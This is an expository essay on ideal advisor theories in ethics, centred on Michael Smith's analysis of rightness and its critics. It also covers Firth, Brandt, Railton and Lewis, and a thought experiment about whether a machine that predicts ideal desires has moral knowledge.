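# Ideal advisor theories of rightness, and whether a machine that predicts ideal desires would have moral knowledge

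## What our better-informed selves would want, and a machine that could predict it

Ideal advisor theories in moral philosophy hold that what is good for a person, or what she ought to do, depends on what she would want for herself if she knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers call this improved version of the person her ideal advisor. Idealization refers to the changes that would turn her into this advisor, such as gaining full information, a more vivid imagination or more coherent desires. The advisor doesn't have to exist, since the theories need only a fact about what the advisor would want.

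Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces part of the inspiration for these accounts to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought, roughly, that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. Later philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts include Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton.

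### When wanting something is not enough

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller named Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is miserable partly because he is homesick, and milk is familiar. But he is also dehydrated, which people often cannot tell from how they feel, and milk is hard to digest, so drinking it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better, but he doesn't want them. If "good for Lonnie" simply meant "what Lonnie wants", the milk would be good for him and the clear fluids would not, which is very hard to believe.

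Railton's remedy is to imagine Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out means to ends. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he found himself in Lonnie's position. The answer is clear fluids. The question must concern Lonnie's position, not Lonnie-Plus's own, because their needs can differ. For example, Lonnie may badly need more information, while Lonnie-Plus already has it all. The philosopher Michael Smith makes a related point about reasons for action in *Ethics and the A Priori*. He distinguishes following the advice of one's ideal self from following its example, and argues that only the advice is a plausible guide for someone whose circumstances are less than ideal.

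Reasons for action raise the same problem as Lonnie's welfare. In a case from Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams feels some pull towards saying that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because if he does drink, his desire and belief together explain why. But Williams concludes that he has no such reason. A desire that depends on a false belief gives him no reason, and neither does a sound desire for gin combined with a false belief about the bottle. A person may also have a reason that she doesn't know about. Desires can also be missing where they ought to be present. In Sobel's example, someone who would love pineapple has no desire for it because they have never tasted it, yet eating some might do them good.

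One could instead conclude that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because health is good, whatever he or a better-informed Lonnie wants. Williams's discussion of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, shows the appeal of keeping the link to desires. Owen's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, since all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of sound deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to enlist. Williams finds it very plausible that claims like the family's are all false if they are meant to hold whatever Owen's motives are. Many people feel something similar about welfare. They find it strange to say that a life is best for someone if it doesn't appeal to her, however well she understands it. Idealization is meant to preserve this connection to what people care about while correcting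 their mistakes.

### Good for her, a reason for her, or right

So far we have applied the idea of an ideal advisor to Lonnie's welfare and the gin drinker's reasons. We can also apply it to moral rightness, which is a third subject. Suppose Ana discovers that a friend made a serious mistake at work, and she must decide whether to report it. We can ask three different questions about her choice, namely whether reporting would be good for her, whether she has a reason to report, and whether reporting is morally right.

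These questions can have different answers. If Ana would lose the friendship by reporting and gain nothing, reporting is probably not good for her. She might still have a strong reason to do it, because people care about more than their own welfare. Sobel observes that theorists of well-being have usually counted only some of a person's informed desires, partly to leave room for deliberate self-sacrifice, while theorists of reasons have typically seen no need to do so.

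The link between rightness and reasons is more controversial. Railton thinks a moral requirement may apply to a rational person who has no reason to obey it. Smith disagrees. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes him as holding it to be a conceptual truth that if an act is right for people in certain circumstances, those people have a reason to do it. Smith's view therefore rules out a case that Railton's allows, in which it is right for Ana to report the mistake but nothing about her gives her a reason to.

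The differences matter for judging objections, because philosophers have criticized different accounts. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, an influential attack published in 1995, concerns what is good for a person. In a review, Norlin (1995) describes the view under attack as the claim that to ask what is good for me is to ask what my fully informed self would have me pursue. Smith's theory is about reasons and rightness. It identifies what we have reason to do with what we would desire ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and right acts with those of a distinctively moral kind that we would desire ourselves to do under the same condition. An objection to the account of welfare therefore does not automatically count against Smith. Ana's advisor might be a poor authority on what would make Ana's life go well and still be the right authority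 on whether she should report her friend. Some arguments do apply to both, though. Sobel defends idealization about well-being and believes that the defence extends without difficulty to reasons.

Smith first set out the full theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and has since revised it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still defends a theory that ties value to what agents would desire under suitable conditions, but now thinks the earlier book's argument for it fails.

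### Making an act right and indicating that it is right

Suppose that reporting the mistake is right, and that a fully rational Ana would want the actual Ana to do it. Either fact might explain the other. Reporting might be right because this advisor would want it, in which case the ideal desire constitutes the act's rightness. Or reporting might be right for some independent reason, perhaps because the mistake will otherwise hurt someone, and the advisor would want it because a fully rational person can see that it is right. The ideal desire would then track the act's rightness without constituting it.

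Both views imply that an act is right whenever the advisor wants it done. They can agree about every act, so no example of a right or wrong act will decide between them. They differ over the order of explanation. Sobel defines subjective accounts of well-being by this order. On such an account, the relevant desires must ground what is good for a person, not just always indicate it.

Railton's theory gives an ideal advisor a central role, but the advisor's wants do not determine what is good for a person. For Railton, the traveller Lonnie's interest in clear fluids consists in facts about his constitution and circumstances, such as the state of his body and the effects of various drinks on it. These facts explain what Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, would want. Railton compares a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and gives a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of radioactive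 decay. The physicist's confidence is well placed because the chance really is one in five, but it does not make the chance one in five. Lonnie-Plus's wants likewise track Lonnie's good. The facts they track are independent of the advisor's verdict, but they are still largely facts about Lonnie, including his tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, so a different traveller might have different interests.

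### Judging an act right and wanting to do it

People who think they ought to do something usually feel at least some inclination to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether this inclination is part of what it is to make a moral judgement or is only common among human beings. This dispute is separate from the question of what makes moral judgements true.

Motivational internalism is the view that a genuine moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation, either in everyone who makes it or at least in everyone rational who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who believes that abortion is wrong and has joined protests outside a clinic. If a friend, Thomson, persuades Jones that abortion is permissible, we would expect Jones to lose the urge to protest. Internalists explain this by the nature of moral judgement. They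 hold that changing your mind about what is right involves changing what you are inclined to do, unless you are depressed, apathetic or weak-willed. Most internalists accept that other desires can outweigh this inclination. Smith holds a conditional version, known as the practicality requirement, on which anyone who judges it right for herself to act is either motivated to act or practically irrational.

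Motivational externalism is the view that someone can, without being irrational, make a genuine moral judgement and not be moved by it. Railton illustrates it with a character borrowed from David Hume, the "sensible knave". Knave knows what justice is. He can tell people who are just from people who merely have the reputation, and he uses the difference in his schemes. He admits that his own attitude is unjust, but asks, "But what is that to me?" In Railton's view, Knave fully understands what he is admitting. Externalists can say that Jones stops protesting because he has a further desire that Knave lacks, such as a desire to do whatever is right. Internalists have to say that Knave either isn't making a genuine moral judgement or is irrational. Much of the debate is about whether there could be an amoralist, a person who sincerely makes moral judgements and is wholly unmoved by them.

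Williams's claim about "internal" reasons differs from motivational internalism, despite the similar name. He claims that Ana has a reason to report only if reporting bears a suitable relation to her own motives. Motivational internalism is a claim about the person making the judgment. If Ana's manager judges that Ana ought to report, Williams's condition concerns Ana's motives, not the manager's.

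### The unmoved predictor

In a variation on Ana's case, a computer system correctly predicts that a fully rational Ana would want the actual Ana to report her friend's mistake. The prediction is not a lucky guess, because the system is generally accurate about such matters. But the system does not care whether Ana reports the mistake. Such a system is an unmoved predictor, meaning an imagined system that accurately predicts what ideal advisors would want and has no desire that it be done. Its accuracy is stipulated for the example and implies nothing about what any existing machine can do.

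The system predicts that a fully rational Ana would want the actual Ana to report. Is the fact it predicts the same as the fact that reporting is right? And does the system, in predicting it, know that reporting is right?

Settling whether facts about ideal desires are the same as facts about rightness does not settle whether the system has moral knowledge. If they are the same, the system might know what Ana's ideal desires are without knowing that they have anything to do with rightness, just as a person who has never learned that water is H2O can know that a glass contains H2O without knowing that it contains water. If they are different, and ideal desires only track what is right, the system might still come to know that reporting is right, provided it had good grounds for treating ideal desires as a sign of rightness, much as a doctor learns of an infection from a reliable test.

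The system's indifference makes it harder to say whether it has moral knowledge. Knowing that an act is right seems to involve judging that it is. Indifference doesn't prevent such a judgement if Railton is correct about Knave, but it may well do so if internalism is true. In that case, the system could have perfect information about Ana's rational desires and no moral knowledge. Smith's position is especially awkward here because it combines the practicality requirement with the claim that a moral judgement is a belief about what one would desire if fully rational, and the system's prediction has very nearly that content.

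However, it does not have quite that content. Smith's requirement applies to a person who judges that it is right for *herself* to act, and the system's prediction is about Ana. An internalist who wants to use the requirement against the system must first say what motivation a judgement about somebody else involves. It might be a wish that Ana report the mistake, or only a readiness to report it if one were in her place. The system lacks the wish by definition, but the definition does not settle whether it has the readiness.

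## Smith's analysis of rightness as what we would want if fully rational

Smith developed his account of rightness to solve a puzzle about moral judgement. The puzzle gave *The Moral Problem* its title, but Smith had stated a version of it five years earlier in Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with two other philosophers. It arises from three claims:

1. When someone judges that it is right for her to do something, she expresses a belief about an objective fact.
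2. Anyone who makes such a judgement has some motivation to act on it, unless something like depression or weakness of will interferes.
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it. Beliefs and desires are separate states, so having a belief never guarantees having a desire.

Each claim is plausible. Moral sentences behave like statements of belief, since we can deny them, put them after "if" and give better or worse grounds for them. If moral judgements necessarily motivate us, that would explain why Jones loses the urge to protest when he changes his mind about abortion. And beliefs do seem separate from desires, because two people can agree that a shop sells milk when only one of them wants any. But if moral judgements are beliefs and necessarily motivate us, then some beliefs apparently do guarantee desires.

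*The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) sorts earlier philosophers by which of three claims they rejected. A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgements express beliefs, Philippa Foot denied that they are necessarily tied to motivation, and John McDowell denied that motivation always needs a separate desire. Smith wants to keep all three claims. He also understands "objective" strictly, so that if two people do the same thing in the same circumstances, either both act rightly or both act wrongly, whatever each of them wants.

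### Building the analysis

Smith starts by distinguishing motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is a desire and a belief that together explain what someone does, while a normative reason is a consideration that justifies doing it. If Williams's gin drinker swallows the petrol, he has a motivating reason because he wants gin and believes that the bottle contains it, but he has no normative reason.

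The analysis has three steps. The first is the claim that people have a normative reason to do whatever it is right for them to do. Foot's comparison with etiquette shows how much this claim assumes. Someone who answers a third-person letter in the first person breaks a rule of etiquette, even if following the rule would serve none of his desires or interests, but nobody thinks he is irrational. Moral rules also apply to people who don't care about them, so Smith has to explain why ignoring morality is a failure of reason when ignoring etiquette is not.

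His explanation depends on the second step, an account of normative reasons. According to Smith, what we have a normative reason to do is what we would desire ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He calls this a platitude, meaning that it is part of the concept of a reason.

The third step separates moral reasons from other reasons. A fully rational version of you might want you to catch an earlier train, but that doesn't make catching it morally right. Smith therefore requires that a right act also have the kind of content proper to morality. In 1994 he described this content only roughly, as concerning people's flourishing or treating them with equal concern and respect. He recalls thinking this description was vague enough for rival moral theories to accept, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much well-being they produce.

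Put together, the steps give this definition:

> An act is right in circumstances C if and only if (a) our fully rational selves would desire that we do it in C, and (b) it is an act of the appropriate moral kind.

On this account, a moral judgement is a belief about what one would desire if fully rational, and such a belief can be true or false. It concerns an objective fact provided that all fully rational people would want the same thing, and Smith holds that they would. He argues that someone who has the belief but lacks the matching desire is incoherent, and so irrational to that extent. The belief and the desire are still separate states, because an irrational person can have one without the other. If these claims about rationality and desire are right, the three original claims are consistent.

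### What full rationality requires

Smith adapted his conditions of full rationality from Williams. As Strandberg sets them out, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all relevant true beliefs and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation involves choosing suitable means to one's ends and imagining the relevant facts properly. It also requires a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible.

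It is fairly clear what having no false beliefs would involve, but less clear what it means for desires to cohere. In his 2024 article, Smith gives the example of someone who is pleased when she imagines a state of affairs, because of what it is like in itself, but who has no tendency to bring it about when she believes she can. Smith thinks her feelings and her motivation fail to fit together. He also thinks our desires face the same pressure towards generality and unity as our moral principles do. We revise a principle when it clashes with our other convictions or draws a distinction we cannot defend, and a desire may need revising for similar reasons.

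None of these conditions uses the word "right", "good" or "reason", because Smith wants to explain what is desirable without presupposing it. He contrasts his view with T. M. Scanlon's, on which something is desirable if there is a reason to desire it. The notion of a reason is already normative. If Smith's conditions avoid normative notions, someone could in principle work out what a fully rational person would want without first settling any moral question.

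We can apply the analysis to Ana, who doesn't want to report her friend. Suppose she wrongly believes that the mistake is harmless, and has never pictured what it could do to a customer. She also wants people in other companies to report mistakes that might injure her. The fully rational Ana would have a correct belief about the harm, know the other relevant facts and imagine the injury vividly. She would also have brought her loyalty to her friend into line with what she wants from strangers. If she would want the actual Ana to report, then the actual Ana has a reason to report, regardless of her present reluctance. Reporting protects people from harm, which plausibly makes it an act of the moral kind, so it is also right.

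The same advisor might want Ana to update her CV in case her colleagues turn against her. That would give Ana a reason to update it, but updating a CV isn't an act of the moral kind. So to pick out the right acts on Smith's analysis, the unmoved predictor would need an accurate list of what Ana's advisor wants and would also have to know which items have moral content.

### An advisor, not an example

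The phrase "what we would desire if we were fully rational" has two readings. On the example model, Ana has a reason to do whatever a fully rational Ana would want to do herself. On the advice model, which Smith prefers, Ana has a reason to do what a fully rational Ana would want the actual Ana to do, given what the actual Ana is like.

Smith supports the advice model with a case adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating loss at squash, you badly want to smash your opponent in the face with your racket. A fully rational version of you would calmly walk over and shake his hand. But if you walked over, you would hit him. The example model implies that you have a reason to walk over anyway. A fully rational advisor would know about your temper and want you to leave the court.

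Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, connects the case to a more general problem called the conditional fallacy. People have some reasons only because they are less than ideal, as Lonnie does if he needs information that Lonnie-Plus already has. The example model leaves such reasons out.

The squash player cannot safely do what the calm self would do. In Smith's 2024 article, he describes a person who *can* copy his ideal self, but only at a cost. This person wants nothing except as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so his ideal self would eat the apple. But the chocolate is right in front of him and he finds himself wanting it more. He can make himself choose the apple only by an act of self-control that hurts. (Smith's example of such a mechanism is a man who pinches himself.)

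The pain of self-control can change the advice. To use invented numbers, suppose the apple would give him 10 units of pleasure and the chocolate 7. If self-control causes 2 units of pain, the apple is still better, by 8 to 7, and the advisor will want him to eat it. If it causes 4 units, the apple is worth only 6, and the advisor will want him to eat the chocolate. On the example model, he should eat the apple in both cases, because his ideal self can choose it without that pain.

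### Is the advisor too accommodating?

Strandberg changes the squash case to challenge the advice model. This time you could walk over and shake hands without hitting your opponent, but you very probably won't manage it. An advisor who knows the odds would presumably want you to leave. Strandberg finds it less plausible that you should leave, since you are able to shake hands and keep your temper.

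The chocolate case doesn't answer this objection, because the man suffers the pain of self-control even if he succeeds, whereas the only reason against walking over to your opponent is that you might behave badly. Smith could reply that the advisor most wants you to shake hands peacefully and, failing that, wants you to leave. I think a sensible advisor would want this, but the definition of rightness would then have to specify which of the two wishes counts.

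Two other critics, Robert Johnson and David Sobel, object that the advice model loses the connection between reasons and motivation. Johnson points out that wanting someone else to leave the court is different from wanting to leave it oneself. The advisor's desire is therefore not a motive to do the recommended act, and the actual player may have no motive to do it either. Sobel adds that a consideration can count as a reason on this model even though it couldn't explain the behaviour of either the player or his ideal self. For example, the angry player may not be moved by the danger of losing control because he may not realize he is about to, and his ideal self isn't moved by it because he is in no such danger. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Williams that a reason must be something a person could act on.

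Tubert replies that good advice already takes account of what a person can do and what she fundamentally cares about. In Tubert's version of the model, the advisor holds fixed the person's unmotivated desires, those that don't rest on other desires. Suppose you have such a desire to spend the day at the beach, and the number 5 bus is the quickest way there, although you don't know it. You have no desire to take that bus, but your desire to be at the beach could lead you to take it, so your reason to take it could explain your doing so. For Tubert, it is enough that there is a possible situation in which, in the same circumstances, you take the bus because it is the quickest way to the beach.

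I think this reply works for reasons like the one to take the bus, but it helps Smith's theory of rightness much less. Suppose Ana doesn't care about customers at all, and her indifference doesn't depend on any mistake. If the advisor must work from what Ana basically cares about, the advisor may have no grounds for wanting her to report. Tubert argues more generally that the advice model can deliver only reasons that depend on the person's own psychology. Smith cannot accept this about moral reasons, because he holds that an act's rightness doesn't depend on what the person happens to want.

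Even Smith's own version may face this difficulty. Strandberg notes that fully rational people could agree completely and still give two people in the same situation different advice, because the two have different desires. Smith could count those desires as part of the situation, as he already does with tastes when he allows that a bar's good wine may be a reason for a wine drinker to go there but not for a beer drinker. Strandberg finds it strained to treat desires as circumstances, and doubts that doing so would preserve objectivity in any interesting sense. Including the squash player's anger seems harmless, because it affects what will happen if he walks over, but including Ana's indifference might excuse her from caring about anyone.

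### Are reasons what we would want if fully rational?

These objections concern which ideal desires matter. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that the more basic assumption behind the second step is false, namely that our reasons depend on what we would want if we were fully rational. He calls this assumption one of two unstable pillars of Smith's theory, the other being the practicality requirement. If Copp is right, we could know exactly what we would want if we were fully rational and still not know what we have reason to do.

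Frank Jackson offers a case in which what is right and what we would want if fully rational seem to differ. It appears in *The Moral Problem* (2024), an issue of Belgrade Philosophical Annual marking thirty years since Smith's book of that name was published. Jane, a doctor, must give a patient one of three drugs. She knows that one of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she thinks each is equally likely to be the cure and has no time to find out more. Drug B would very probably cure him partially. In fact, A is the complete cure.

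Jackson believes that Jane ought to give B, because it is wrong to take unjustified risks with someone's life even if no harm results. But a fully rational Jane would have all the relevant true beliefs, so she would know that A is the cure and would want the actual Jane to give it. Smith's analysis therefore wrongly implies that Jane ought to give A.

Some philosophers think that Jane really ought to give A, although she cannot know this. Jackson argues that Smith has a problem even if they are right. A conscientious doctor would still give B, and the natural explanation is that she believes B is the right choice. On Smith's analysis, she would have to believe that she would want B if she were fully rational. But Jane knows this is false, because with full information she would want whichever of A and C is the cure.

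Smith can respond by distinguishing objective from subjective reasons. In his 2024 article, he says that the earlier book was about objective reasons, which depend on the facts, and explains how to derive subjective reasons from how desirable each outcome is and how likely the person thinks it is. If a complete cure is worth 10, a partial cure 6 and death −100, A and C each have an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −100) = −45, while B's is close to 6. Jane therefore has an objective reason to give A, but a much stronger subjective reason to give B.

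Jackson doesn't think such a distinction settles the matter. People who disagree about what Jane ought to do are disagreeing about ethics, and giving each answer its own sense of "ought" implies that they don't disagree. He suggests that Smith drop the requirement of full information. That would help with Jane's case but create a problem with Lonnie's. Lonnie seems to have a reason to drink clear fluids, but a fully rational self who shared his ignorance might not want him to.

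### Right, permissible and obligatory

When we say that Ana did the right thing by reporting, we might mean that she was obliged to report, or only that she did nothing wrong. Smith's definition leaves open which is meant. Strandberg notes that it is also unclear whether Smith means *a* reason or the strongest reason overall, and *a* desire or the strongest one. The difference matters because a fully rational Ana might have some desire that the actual Ana report and some desire that she protect her friend.

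Joshua Gert, in the same issue of the Belgrade Philosophical Annual, examines how moral reasons could determine what is obligatory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the moral reasons for Ana to report have a weight of 6, and that her only reasons to stay silent are non-moral and have a weight of 8. On one view, moral obligation depends on moral reasons alone, so Ana is obliged to report even though her reasons taken together favour silence. Her fully rational self would then advise her to act wrongly, which Gert considers disastrous.

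Another view is that an act is wrong only if the moral reasons against it outweigh all the reasons for it, moral and non-moral. On this view, Ana's silence is permissible, because the moral reasons against it have a weight of 6 and the reasons for it have a weight of 8. If the moral reasons for reporting had a weight of 10, staying silent would be both wrong and irrational. This view guarantees that rational people never act wrongly, but Gert objects that it gives some non-moral reasons an influence they shouldn't have. Offering someone more money to kill your boss doesn't bring the killing any closer to being permissible.

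Gert argues that Smith first allowed that acting immorally could sometimes be rational, but later held that it never is. Gert prefers a view close to the first, on which doing what morality requires is always rational but refusing is not always irrational. For example, morality might require a woman to give a wrongly accused man a truthful alibi at great personal sacrifice. Gert thinks she would not be irrational whether she told the truth or lied to save herself. To defend this, he gives up the idea that moral and non-moral reasons are weighed on a single scale.

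In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith also says that he used to equate being right with being obligatory, but now thinks "right" is better understood as "permissible". He acknowledges that this complicates his statement of the original problem. It also seems to complicate the definition of rightness, because if Ana could report equally well by phone or by email, both are permissible, but her advisor need not want her to use either one in particular.

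In 2024, Smith conceded that the book had never explained how rightness relates to wrongness, permissibility and obligation. He first settled on a view when Gert pressed him in correspondence, but he has since abandoned it. He now defines an act as obligatory if there is a decisive moral reason to do it, wrong if there is a decisive moral reason not to do it, and permissible if it isn't wrong. On this account, moral reasons are those that people have regardless of what they desire.

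These definitions make it harder to infer obligations from an advisor's wishes. Suppose that reporting would also help Ana's career, which adds a non-moral reason with a weight of 3. The reasons for reporting then total 9, against 8 for silence, so her advisor would most want her to report. But the moral reasons have a weight of only 6, so they are not decisive and Ana may permissibly say nothing. Predicting only which act her advisor would most want is therefore not enough to distinguish this case from one in which silence would be wrong.

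## How Firth, Brandt, Railton and Lewis idealize, and what each says about motivation

Like Smith with his fully rational advisor, Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis each use an idealized figure to explain value or rightness, but they disagree about whom to idealize and how. They also disagree with Smith, to varying degrees, about whether a person who accepts the figure's verdict must be moved by it.

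### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth proposed that to say an act is right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer is not an improved version of the person who has to act. If Ana and her manager disagree about whether Ana should report her friend's mistake, they are disagreeing about how the same kind of observer would react, and this observer need not resemble either of them.

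Firth gives the observer six traits:

- Omniscience about non-ethical facts: the observer knows all of them.
- Omnipercipience: the observer can picture any state of affairs as vividly as if perceiving it.
- Disinterestedness: the observer has no special interest in any particular person or thing.
- Dispassionateness: the observer has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such, for example jealousy or personal hatred.
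- Consistency: the observer always reacts to the same act in the same way.
- Normality in every other respect.

Firth's observer can still mind if a customer gets hurt, because he defines "disinterested" and "dispassionate" more narrowly than the ordinary words suggest. A disinterested observer lacks only particular interests, which are those we cannot describe without naming or pointing to an individual. Ana's wish that *her* friend should keep his job is particular, but a disinterested observer can still wish that people not be injured. Similarly, a dispassionate observer can be distressed at the thought of the customer's injury, as long as the distress doesn't depend on who the customer is.

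For Firth, the reaction that counts is the experience of an act as called for or ruled out, which someone could have before forming any moral opinion. A crooked picture can seem to call for straightening in a somewhat similar way. Firth can't use the judgement that the act is right, because his definition would then be circular.

Firth's theory is attractive partly because it leaves room for real disagreement. If Ana and her manager were each describing their own feelings, both could be correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth avoids this problem because his theory is both absolutist and dispositional. A moral claim is true because of how an ideal observer would be disposed to react, and this does not vary with the speaker. If Ana says that reporting is right and her manager denies it, one of them is mistaken.

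However, the theory does not guarantee that either of them will be motivated to act. Ana might believe that any ideal observer would experience her silence as ruled out, yet not care what such an observer would experience. Firth's analysis does not imply that she would be irrational. To connect her judgement with her motives, he would have to add that she wants to share the observer's responses, which may be false.

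Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the observer whose reactions settle moral questions should be passionate, partly because passion motivates action. But this would not solve the problem with Ana, because the passion would be the observer's and Ana could still be indifferent to it.

### Brandt's tested desires

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt starts from actual people and asks which of their desires would survive what he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect the desire. Nobody praises her, threatens her or tells her what she ought to want, so any change has to come from the facts. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it, and irrational if the process would extinguish it.

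Brandt drew on the psychology of learning. He thought that people acquire many desires by association, and that these desires can fade if they keep noticing that the association doesn't hold. For example, a man who grew up poor may be unable to bear spending money on heating, although he now has plenty. His aversion is irrational if it would fade when he repeatedly pictured his bank balance and an evening in a warm flat. If it would persist however often he did this, it is rational in Brandt's sense, even if his friends find it absurd.

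Brandt requires less information than Firth or Smith. He includes only facts that the science of the person's own day accepts or that publicly accessible evidence supports. Unlike Smith, he doesn't require the surviving desires to form a coherent whole. He judges each desire by the effect that the facts would have on it.

This reliance on effects can produce strange results, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard raised this kind of worry. Suppose someone would lose all desire to eat with her friends if she kept vividly picturing digestion. Brandt's test seems to imply that her desire to eat with them was irrational. Yet she has made no mistake about dinner, and nothing seems wrong with the desire.

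Brandt then defines wrongness in terms of fully rational people, those whose desires have passed the test. An act is wrong if it would violate any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for the society in question, assuming they expected to spend their lives there. For Brandt, a moral code includes people's motivation to follow its rules, their guilt when they break them and their disapproval when others do.

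We would therefore compare codes to find out whether it would be wrong for Ana to stay silent. One code might require people to report any dangerous mistake at work, and another might make an exception for friends. Fully rational people would consider the injuries each code would prevent, how hard it would be to teach, and how it would affect friendships. Ana's own tested desires don't settle whether her silence would be wrong, because she might rationally want to protect her friend even though every code that fully rational people would support forbids it.

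The extra step also weakens the connection with motivation. Being motivated to follow a moral code is part of having absorbed it. But Ana can believe that fully rational people would support a code that she hasn't absorbed herself. Even if she were fully rational, she might not be motivated to follow it. She could have good reason to support a rule against theft, because it protects her property, and still gain by stealing when nobody would find out. Brandt defines wrongness in terms of what she would support for her society, which leaves open whether she would want to comply on every occasion.

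### Railton on a person's good

Railton acknowledges a debt to Brandt's work on rational desire. But while Brandt asks which desires would survive the information, Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of the dehydrated traveller Lonnie, would want to want if he were in Lonnie's position. This question helps with the dinner example, because a woman put off food by everything she knows about digestion could still want her ordinary self to go on enjoying meals with friends.

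Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that the informed self needs some standard for turning his own desires into advice. Suppose he wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We shouldn't conclude that hard work would be good for the actual self, because the informed self may want to see him suffer. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting to promote his well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain.

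Railton's wording in the Lonnie case suggests a partial reply. Lonnie-Plus is thinking about a position he would occupy himself, so he doesn't need benevolence towards another person to want to avoid a stomach ache there. This reply works only if he cares about himself in that position in the ordinary way, which full information alone may not guarantee.

Railton wants a person's good to explain events as well as to guide choices. In his continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then buys several bottles of 7-Up because the drink is familiar, and recovers. After similar experiences on later trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels ill abroad, though he may never find out that he was dehydrated. Railton explains the change by saying that trial and error has brought Lonnie's wants closer to his real interests. He adds that this process is unreliable, and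 that many people never discover some of their most basic interests.

Railton also treats the connection between a person's good and her motives as psychological. When we wonder whether something we want is really good for us, we usually suspect that we know too little or that a few attractive features have captivated us. If we learned that our fully informed selves would want us not to want it, the suspicion would grow, and we would presumably feel that this counted against going ahead. But we might still want it, and Railton allows that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires us to stop.

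### Railton on what is morally right

Railton accepts that some people might, because of how they are made, have a real interest in something cruel, which would then be part of their good. He thinks it better to call such an interest morally bad than to deny that it could be part of anyone's good. He therefore needs a separate account of morality.

Railton proposes that an act is morally right to the degree that it is rational from what he calls a social point of view. We count equally the interests of everyone the act might affect, and ask what would best satisfy them given full and vivid information. To compare two people's interests, we imagine being each person in turn and ask in which case having that person's interest satisfied would matter more to us. Railton assumes that fully informed people would give fairly similar answers. The theory resembles utilitarianism in adding up benefits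 and harms, but it doesn't reduce them all to a single good such as happiness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting the mistake would leave Ana 3 units worse off and her friend 8, but would spare customers a loss of 20. Reporting is then better than silence by 9 units, so it is right. Ana's informed self plays no special part in this calculation and might well prefer that she stay silent. An unmoved predictor that knew only what Ana's informed self wanted for her therefore could not tell whether she should report. It would also need to know the interests of her friend and the customers.

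This account explains why Railton, unlike Smith, thinks that a rational person may have no reason to obey a moral requirement. He says, for example, that it could be true that he himself ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve neither his existing aims nor his real interests. What is right depends on a point of view that includes everyone else's as well as his own.

He defends this conclusion by comparing morality with logic. Suppose someone has confused two old acquaintances and so holds contradictory beliefs about one of them. Logically, he ought not to hold both. But finding the contradiction would take an enormous amount of thought, and he may never need to resolve it, so he may have no reason to look for it. We don't conclude that logic is subjective or that its standards don't apply to him. Similarly, Hume's knave cannot escape his moral duties just by having knavish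 desires.

This explains why Smith, in his symposium with colleagues, counts Railton among the philosophers who deny any necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. On their view, moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to act on them, but the desire is not part of the belief. Some will feel that this takes away morality's authority. Railton doubts that anyone could show that moral conduct serves every possible set of aims. He would rather ask how to change social arrangements so that acting morally is more often rational given people's actual aims.

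### Lewis on what we would desire to desire

In his part of the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Lewis defined value rather than rightness. He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He devoted most of the theory to explaining the terms of this definition.

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Valuing differs from desiring because people can have desires they wish they didn't have. An addict who intensely wants a drug but hates wanting it doesn't value the drug. If someone feels no interest in other people's troubles but wishes she did, she values a concern for others that she doesn't yet have.

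For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance humanly possible with the thing we are evaluating. To find out whether solitude is a value, we have to imagine, thoroughly and in detail, what it would be like to live with it and without it, and then see whether we desire to desire it. Reading about hermits is not enough. Unlike Smith, Lewis does not require us to know every relevant fact. His condition leaves open whether someone could predict what we would desire to desire without doing the imagining.

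Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that the scope of "we" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. A speaker can talk about value on behalf of everyone if everyone would value the same things, but he speaks only for himself if no one else shares his dispositions.

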